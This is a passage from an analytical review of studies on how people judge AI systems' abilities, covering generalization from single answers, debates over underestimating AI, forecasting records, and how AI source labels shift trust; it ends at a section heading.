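People can also project onto AI their own sense of which questions are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on economist Emily Oster's parenting website, ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of staff-checked answers. When the match is wrong, the user gets a good answer to a different question.

One parent asked for the best car seat and got advice on brands of baby food. Another asked the same question in slightly different words and got advice on where to install the seat. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably make the second mistake.

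The researchers found five such pairs of real exchanges. They then showed 905 parents and would-be parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. One group saw the more understandable failures and the other saw the stranger ones. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles, and 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, which is only about 15 people compared with 6.

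Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so its actual accuracy can't explain the difference. Even the "understandable" failures weren't very understandable. Other parents typically put the chance that a reasonable person would make them at 13% to 25%, compared with 0.5% to 12% for the strange ones. This modest difference still made participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fall 80% more after the strange failures.

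The answers may not have been equally useless, though. Both answers in each pair had the same median rating for usefulness, but in all five pairs the stranger one had a lower average, by 0.14 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale. None of these gaps was statistically significant on its own. The effect on people's choices remained when the researchers controlled for usefulness, so the difference in usefulness probably isn't the main explanation.

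In the MIT interview, Raux suggested that when developers train a model, they could consider how much each kind of mistake damages trust. That might stop people from abandoning a good chatbot over one odd answer. But if training removed only the odd-looking mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to notice.

### How far people generalize from one answer

An ability model suits school maths well because school maths is a single field. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied many fields at once in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the *human generalization function* as how people who see a language model answer one question correctly or incorrectly form a belief about whether it will answer another correctly.

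Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had done on a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so one success or failure doesn't seem to change expectations everywhere. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities as more closely related than others, so a result in physics affects what they expect in maths but a result in literature doesn't.

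Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds, and used its predictions to pick more informative pairs. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures measure how often beliefs change, not by how much. The difference need not reflect a bias against AI, since someone who expects a model to succeed learns more from a failure than from a success. One participant gave the reason "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

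If people generalize badly about what a model can do, a more capable model can give them more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic. Its user realizes this, asks it only arithmetic questions and always gets right answers. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, and asks it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, a third of the answers will be wrong.

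To look for this in real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a single question the score is:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. The weight α says how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. Using the model is worthwhile when the expected benefit, b, is at least as large as the expected cost, α × (1 − b). Rearranging gives the threshold:

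b ≥ α / (1 + α)

If both mistakes are equally bad, α is 1 and the person should use the model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right. If trusting a wrong answer is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 pairs of questions and divided by the total weight, so that a perfect score is 1. These are the results for four of the eight models they tested:

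| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident in them.

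The scores support only a weaker conclusion. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers carry almost all the weight, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. Because the team divided by the total weight, making fewer mistakes barely improves a model's score. GPT-4's 0.379 means people would have been about 62% confident, on average, in the answers it got wrong. The figure for Alpaca, a much weaker model, was about 61%, so GPT-4 could have made far fewer mistakes than Alpaca and still come last.

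The scores do fit the more modest claim that people who see a capable model succeed may grow more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, if they can't tell where it will fail.

Even that claim rests on indirect evidence, because the beliefs in this test came from the BERT model's estimates of how people would react rather than from people judging GPT-4 or Alpaca. The gap between first and last place at 99% is small enough that using estimates could affect the result. Both the survey and the scores concern what people infer from one answer, whereas regular users have seen hundreds. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier.

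A smaller experiment by the same team used people's actual beliefs. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without being told whether a person or an AI had given them, and predicted how the same person or AI would do on another question. The people whom participants were more confident about were right more often, but this relationship was much less clear for AI. This is more direct evidence that people generalize in a way that suits other people better than AI, but it covers only two subjects, and the human answers came from 15 people.

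### Whether human difficulty still predicts what AI can do

Judging AI as one would judge a person misleads people only when AI's successes and failures don't match what people find easy or hard. More recent tests suggest that they partly match. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and to language models, and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were correct. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, so anyone who expected it to fail on those puzzles would have badly underestimated it.

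Models also fail at some tasks that people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with spelling rules. The puzzles that were hard for people and for models again overlapped, but the models missed "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them. Difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people. Experience with one model may therefore be a better guide to another than one's own sense of difficulty, but this is only suggestive because the two comparisons used different measures.

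Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. For someone who knows little about a system, it is reasonable to guess at first that it will do worse on tasks people find hard. Learning task by task would eventually be more accurate, but it would take longer and could put people off a useful tool in the meantime.

If models keep improving, projection should lead people to underestimate them more often, especially on hard problems, where the participants in 2023 expected models to do worst. People would still overestimate a model on any easy tasks it continued to fail.

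## The view that most people underestimate AI

Some researchers and commentators think underestimating AI is already the main mistake people make, and that projection is only part of the reason. They argue that most people have never used the best models, that people remember the silliest failures they have seen, and that when AI does something people thought it couldn't, they decide the task never needed intelligence.

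In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), he thought many people had based their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

### Free models, old models and famous failures

Few people pay for the best models. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (July 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about 6%. Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, according to CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI*, though some people have a subscription through work.

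Users may not realize that they are talking to an old model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker model than OpenAI's best, one that gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. People might reasonably expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. The complaint goes back to at least 2023, when the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, asked audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used. Almost everyone had used the free version, but almost no one had used GPT-4, then the best model. Mollick thought giving away the "bad" AI was causing people to miss why a minority found the technology so important.

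Famous failures could mislead people even if they weighed each one correctly. Suppose 900 million people each ask a model one question a week, and one answer in ten thousand is ridiculous. That makes 90,000 ridiculous answers a week. Because hardly anyone shares the ordinary answers, a handful of widely shared ridiculous ones can make the model look hopeless.

Part of Karpathy's argument also supports the doubters. In the passage Willison quotes, Karpathy says that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles very simple questions while its top paid coding model can spend an hour reorganizing a whole code base. AI has improved so fast at programming partly because a computer can test whether code works, which makes it easier to train models on, and partly because businesses pay well for it. But Axios reports that the most common use of chatbots is basic information search. Someone who uses a chatbot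 that way and sees little improvement may be right about their own tasks, and wrong only in assuming the same of programming or mathematics.

### Whether people who use AI more judge it better

People who use AI think more highly of it than people who don't. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Most non-users had a negative opinion of AI's capabilities, while users overwhelmingly had a positive one. But only about 62 participants were non-users, and people who already thought AI was useless had little reason to try it.

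*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey from August 2024. Users expected AI to have a better impact than non-users did, even after adjustment for age, education, politics and other traits. The paper warns that the survey can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimists are more likely to use it. The survey also asked about AI's impact, and someone who expects AI to do harm may still think it very capable.

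Neither survey compared people's opinions with how well AI performs, so neither shows that users are more accurate. Some users clearly overestimate AI. One participant told Li and colleagues, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based". When the researchers asked participants to explain their opinion of AI's capabilities, 55% of the answers were entirely positive and only 15% mentioned made-up facts.

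Anthropic found in March 2026 that experienced users take on more difficult tasks and succeed more often, Axios reports. This fits the idea that beginners see less of what a model can do, but people whose tasks suit AI are also the most likely to keep using it. A better test would give the best paid model to a random half of a group of free users for a month, then ask the whole group to predict how well that model would do on a set of tasks.

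### Researchers who understate what AI can do

Researchers can also rely on outdated evidence. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that people studying language models tried so hard to avoid hype that they often made the best systems sound much weaker than they were.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered passages in a reading test in ways that fooled AI systems but not people. Later systems did much better on the same altered passages. Scores on the test measure how closely the answers match the correct ones, out of 100.

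| System | Year | Original test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

Yet a prominent 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". XLNet still had the weakness, but it lost 20 points on the altered passages, compared with 42 for ReasoNet.

Even new research may describe old models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. The delay is understandable because good analysis takes time. But readers will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, and may doubt that the successes are real.

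Bowman also warns about *adversarial* test sets, which researchers build from questions that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 98% of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 200 it missed. The model will score about 0% on the new test, and similar models will do badly too. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but the score is almost useless for estimating how often the model fails in general, as is a collection of screenshots of chatbot blunders.

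Some researchers may emphasize failures to discourage companies from using harmful systems. Bowman thinks this backfires. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say the system doesn't understand language. It may then ignore their warnings that the system is biased, even if those warnings are correct. People who think AI is weaker than it is will also prepare badly for more powerful systems.

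Bowman therefore proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Reports of successes need fewer such details because developers try to preserve successes in the next model and fix failures. Bowman doesn't deny that hype is also a problem, probably a worse one in company publicity and the media. The case studies show that misleading citations existed, but not how common they were or what readers came to believe.

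Claims about what AI can't do go out of date faster now than they did in 2021. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that most experts agreed AI could not solve maths problems that require novel insight. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's earlier view that AI would probably not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. By June, Claude Fable had finished one of the games in about 50 hours.

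### When a solved task stops counting as intelligence

Chess was once a standard example of a game that required intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many people attributed its success to brute calculation. Computer scientists use the term *AI effect* for this habit of discounting whatever machines have learned to do.

Changing the standard can be reasonable, because a machine's success can show that a task required less intelligence than people thought. Someone who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent could still predict that it would win its next game. The change leads to underestimation only if it makes people expect AI to fail at things it can do.

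Bowman gives the example of a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller, which argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Other researchers cited the argument as though it showed that models must perform badly. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it, but a system could fail to learn meaning in that sense and still translate well.

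People sometimes dispute whether AI has met the standard at all. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

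A contest against live opponents has since answered much of it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot, so someone who says the best people remain ahead isn't necessarily changing the standard to suit the result.

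Some forecasters now rate AI more highly than they once did. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to human performance at forecasting. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which de Neufville still thinks was probably true at the time.

### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

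In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd makes the broadest case that people underestimate AI. He compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress, up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, and Todd joined it in August 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a round held that summer, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

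| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
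| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, and most people's were even lower. The 2054 date is the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

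Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. "Slightly" understates the leaders' error, since Todd advises assuming that whatever they predict for six months' time will take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

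Todd's own early forecasts were too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last. Todd had also assumed that benchmark scores rise by steady amounts, but early on they tend to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

### Whether the choice of forecasts favors the conclusion

Todd started with his own forecasts, then added other people's answers to the same questions, the survey of researchers, and some well-known predictions. This is a reasonable way to review his own record, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of AI forecasts.

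The timing also favors the conclusion. Todd scored the forecasts in October, though several were for the end of the year. When a score or a company's revenue is rising, a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong before the deadline, but one that is too high can't. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 doesn't yet count as a miss, though Todd says it may prove too optimistic. Scoring early will therefore find more forecasts that were too low, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. But early scoring can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath.

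The forecasting errors aren't independent either. A better model tends to score higher on both maths and programming tests, so someone who failed to foresee one burst of progress would have been wrong about all of those tests.

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by early September, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four all predicted faster progress than occurred, such as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But loud predictions tend to be extreme, and five is a very small sample.

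Questions set before the answers were known are a fairer test. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 that had been settled. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't just cautious about all technology.

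This supports Todd's claim about superforecasters, though the evidence covers only four benchmarks. The order was different for forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

The claim that "almost everyone" underestimates AI is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecasts were too high on one programming test (88%, when the result was 81%) and too low on tests of computer use (60% against 73%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%). Most of the forecasters were recruited through an AI newsletter and its posts on X, and half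 expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who already expected fast progress were therefore roughly right about these benchmarks.

Even they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of only $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue is only an indirect sign of capability because it also depends on prices and sales. It can also fall short of forecasts. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

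### Expecting too little of AI while trusting it too much

These forecasts are about future systems, mostly the best of them, while Bowman, Karpathy and Mollick are mainly concerned with what the best systems can already do. People also judge whether a particular answer is right and how often the chatbot they use gets such questions right. None of this evidence bears on the first judgment, and the surveys of users touch on the second but don't measure it.

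Someone can therefore expect too little progress from AI and still believe too many of its answers, like the tenant who accepts its wrong reading of a lease but insists that no AI could do original mathematics. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, but they could still underestimate how fast it will improve.

Correcting people's underestimates of the best AI systems could make them overestimate weaker ones more. Someone who learns that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem will have a better idea of what the best systems can do. But if they then ask an old model in voice mode whether two medicines are safe to take together, they may trust its answer more than they should.

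## The view that beliefs formed beforehand outweigh what AI does

The fourth view is that the beliefs people bring to AI shape their judgment of it more than the system's behavior does. If a calculator and a stranger both gave 408 as the answer to 17 × 24, most people would rightly be surer of the calculator's answer, because they know calculators almost never get multiplication wrong. People bring similar beliefs to AI. Someone who expects machines to be exact may take a short, flat answer as a sign of precision, while someone who expects them to be mindless may take the same answer as a canned reply.

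The best evidence comes from experiments in which a person and a machine behave identically, or in which the same text carries different labels. If people still rate the two differently, the difference must come from what they believe about the source.

### Identical choices by a person and a machine

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments on this. In the first, participants picked which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers adjusted the faintness until each participant was right about 60% to 75% of the time. Participants then watched another person and a robot make the same kind of choice, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each one seemed. Although the same formulas, based on an earlier participant's results, generated the choices and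 response times of both, participants gave the robot an average of 54 and the person 46.

Other experiments changed the agents' behavior, their description or the task.

| What the agents did | Participants | Average rating of the machine | Average rating of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the pattern, at human speed | 113 | 54 | 46 |
| Found the pattern, at a fast and regular machine-like speed | 109 | 64 | 52 |
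| The same, but with a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot, and no pictures of the agents | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| Chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population | 59 | 63 | 59 |
| Named the emotion on a face | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Participants paid attention to behavior. They thought quicker choices were more confident, especially when the robot made them. They also rated right choices higher than wrong ones, although nobody told them which were right. In the first experiment, a right choice raised the rating by 11 points and the robot label raised it by 9. The label had the larger effect in the second experiment (12 points, against 9 for correctness), and correctness had the larger effect in the third (14 points, against 9 for the label). Belief about the source therefore mattered about as much as performance in these experiments, where observers could barely see the patterns.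 Performance probably matters more when people can easily check an answer.

Another experiment, with 52 participants, tested whether people act on these impressions. Participants made a choice, saw what a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched 30% of the time overall. They switched more often when the adviser was the algorithm, although both advisers were equally accurate.

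Switching more often for the algorithm can be perfectly logical. With two options, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. If *s* is how often you think you are right, *a* is how often you think the adviser is right, and the two of you make mistakes independently, then:

chance that the adviser is right = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

Suppose you think you are right 70% of the time, other people 60% and the algorithm 90%. When a person disagrees with you, there is a 39% chance that they are right, so you should keep your answer. When the algorithm disagrees, the chance is 79%, so you should switch. If the algorithm is actually right only 60% of the time, your reasoning is still sound, but your estimate of 90% is wrong.

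The machine had no overall advantage when the task was naming emotions, but ratings depended on whether participants watched the person or the machine first. Those who watched the person first rated the machine higher (71 against 67), and those who watched the machine first rated the person higher (73 against 69). Some said afterwards that the other people's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have raised their opinion of the machine.

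### Where the impression of confidence comes from

The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the difference. The 57 participants watched two algorithms find patterns and learned after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Colombatto and Fleming then made both right 65% of the time and stopped showing which choices were right. Participants rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55, so a good record makes later choices seem more confident.

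Beliefs about accuracy may not be the whole explanation. A difference of 25 percentage points in past accuracy changed the ratings by less than 4 points, while ratings of the machine and the person in the pattern task differed by 9 to 12 points. For beliefs about accuracy alone to explain that gap, participants would have had to expect a very large difference in accuracy between machines and people. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people may also tend to see AI as confident, whatever they think of its accuracy.

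The final samples had only 52 to 113 people. The agents only chose between a few options and never explained themselves as a chatbot would. The researchers planned the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

People can also think someone is confident without thinking he is accurate, as with a salesman who seems very sure of himself but is usually wrong. For chatbots, the impression of high confidence may even be correct, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found recent models overconfident on average. Better evidence of overestimation comes from a question at the end of each experiment about how well the agents had done. In all five experiments on patterns and populations, participants thought the machine had done better than the person, though both had performed the same.

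### What happens when identical work carries an AI label

The machine label raised people's opinion in those experiments, but on written work an AI label more often lowers it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Telling readers that AI had written a piece, or helped to write it, lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. Readers seemed to rate the writing lower because they found it less authentic. They may not have been underestimating AI, since a person can believe that AI writes good love poems and still not want one.

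Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, came closer to measuring beliefs about capability, because they asked participants which of two passages better matched a given style. GPT-4 wrote one passage, and the other came from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story in 99 styles. The 556 participants saw no labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

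| Labels | How often people chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages until they knew where the passages came from. Some of the difference may be due to Queneau's fame, since the label named him. The researchers repeated the test with plainer labels, but only with AI models as judges.

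Putting Queneau's name on GPT-4's text didn't help it when people could check the work. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose that version, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as Queneau's. The groups are too small to show that the famous name made people less likely to choose it, but the name clearly didn't make them overlook the mistakes.

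For factual text, the results are mixed. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as somewhat less reliable when they thought AI had written it, and just as much so when they thought a human had worked with AI. The label did not affect how easy the advice seemed to understand. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made the same article seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults. In *Human or machine?*, translations labeled as AI work scored 12.35 out of 15 for quality and those labeled as human work scored 13.67. Participants also made more changes to the translations labeled as AI work.

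But *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who saw an AI label with 391 who saw no source, and found no significant difference in how trustworthy the text seemed. A review of 47 studies of news, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found that the effect of an AI label on credibility was usually absent or depended on factors such as the topic and the label's wording. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet the messages changed their policy views about as much as when the label named a human author.

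Strong beliefs about AI can cancel out, leaving an average effect of zero. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a very short story and found no overall penalty for an AI label, though the study could easily have missed a penalty as small as 6%. However, people who liked AI more were more willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, but not when it carried a human one.

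Two studies of empathy compared the effects of labels and text, and neither supports the claim that beliefs about the source outweigh the text. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants read replies to medical questions from physicians and a chatbot, with true or false labels. They rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic whatever the label, but they also rated any reply as more empathic if they thought a physician had written it. Chatbot replies labelled as a physician's received the highest ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI's relationship advice to human advice under every label. However, 31% of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the labels.

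Readers who think an article is less accurate because it has an AI label may not be making a mistake. If they can't check the facts, they should use what they know about the source, as they would with a calculator or a gossip magazine. They underestimate AI only if its articles are more accurate than they think. Readers' reactions are harder to defend in Lin and Zhang's 2026 experiment with 433 people, where an AI label made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible, so readers became worse at telling them apart.

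### The tasks people think suit machines

People generally expect machines to be good at calculating and measuring, and worse at work that seems to need feeling or taste. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and when the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. For example, they preferred AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They preferred a person for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though AI does these as well as people or better.

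Preferring a person for those tasks doesn't show that people underestimate AI. A patient may know that AI is better at recognizing skin cancer and still want a doctor who knows their history. People can also see the same task differently. A recruiter may consider sorting job applications routine, while the applicants consider it personal.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average bias against AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People were more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business. They also reacted worst to robots, whereas Colombatto and Fleming's participants thought the robot more confident, competent and trustworthy than the person. These findings are compatible because Zehnle and colleagues included feelings and choices as well as judgments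 of ability. When they looked only at judgments of competence and performance, the bias had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

Expectations also vary between countries. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 601 people in China, Europe and the United States rate the capability of traffic cameras, with and without AI, from the same pictures and descriptions. The ratings differed by region, although nobody had seen the systems work. But participants may have imagined the cameras on their own country's roads, where the same system could be more or less useful.

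In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to show that beliefs formed beforehand change how people read. They gave students two unlabeled passages on the same topic, one by a Chinese chatbot and one by a student. The chatbot's passage had a clear structure but cited made-up research, while the student's was lively but poorly argued. Over 90% of readers correctly guessed which one came from AI. Some praised the AI passage for its logic and evidence, and others criticized it for lacking them. Some classes had first received a 30-minute lesson on logical argument. They scored the student's passage lower than the other classes did, but their scores for the AI passage were not significantly different.

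Cun and colleagues conclude that readers' opinions of AI's logic shaped their ratings, but their evidence is weak. They asked for those opinions after the reading, so the passages may have influenced them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) warns of the same problem in studies of art, where people who like a picture tend to assume that a person made it. The averages Cun and colleagues report also seem to contradict their conclusion, since the students who preferred the AI passage had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic than those who preferred the student-written one.

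### How quickly experience corrects a first impression

In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, participants watched each agent make 88 choices. The gap between the robot and the person was largest at the start and shrank as they watched, but it didn't disappear. The initial gap was especially large among participants who had just watched the person, which suggests that direct comparison makes people think more about what kind of agent they are judging. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a similar result from Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb profiles. Saying that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

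Experience corrects people's beliefs less when they never find out which answers were right, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Prior beliefs can even keep people from treating a disagreement as evidence against an algorithm. If you think an algorithm is right 90% of the time and it contradicts you, you will probably conclude that you were wrong and think no less of the algorithm.

First impressions can lead people to rate AI too high or too low. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people tended to overestimate AI agents compared with themselves, but later underestimated a model if they had seen its weaknesses early on. People who started with high expectations also lost trust when the system didn't meet those expectations.

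The team then watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. All had used other AI assistants, and most thought of Copilot as a kind of search engine. This was roughly right, since Copilot bases its answers on web searches. But they also brought habits from web searching, such as watching for paid results, and from university, where a citation usually supports the claim next to it. Most trusted Copilot's citations without opening them. The students were mostly young women at one university, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are elsewhere.

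One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and opened a link that it cited. The student considered the page reliable because it came from a National Health Service trust. The page was about a course called Sage and Thyme, which teaches people how to talk to someone in distress. The student noticed this only after the interviewer asked what the page was about. The mismatch raised some doubt, but the student still thought Copilot's answer was correct because it sounded logical.

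## Whether a fast answer looks better or worse

How people interpret a delay also depends on what they expect of machines. If a calculator took ten seconds to multiply two numbers, most people would suspect a fault. But if a doctor took that long to answer a hard question, the patient would probably assume the doctor was thinking. Chatbots resemble both, so a fast answer could look competent or careless. Or time may hardly matter, and people may give credit for work they can see.

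Experiments also differ in which aspect of speed they vary. *Time to decide* is how long a system takes to reach its answer, which users may know only because someone tells them. The *delay before the first word* is how long they wait for a reply to begin. The text can then appear all at once or word by word as the model writes it (*streaming*). A chatbot that takes 30 seconds to finish a reply might leave the screen blank for 25 of them and then write quickly, or it might start immediately and write slowly.

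### Slow predictions from people and algorithms

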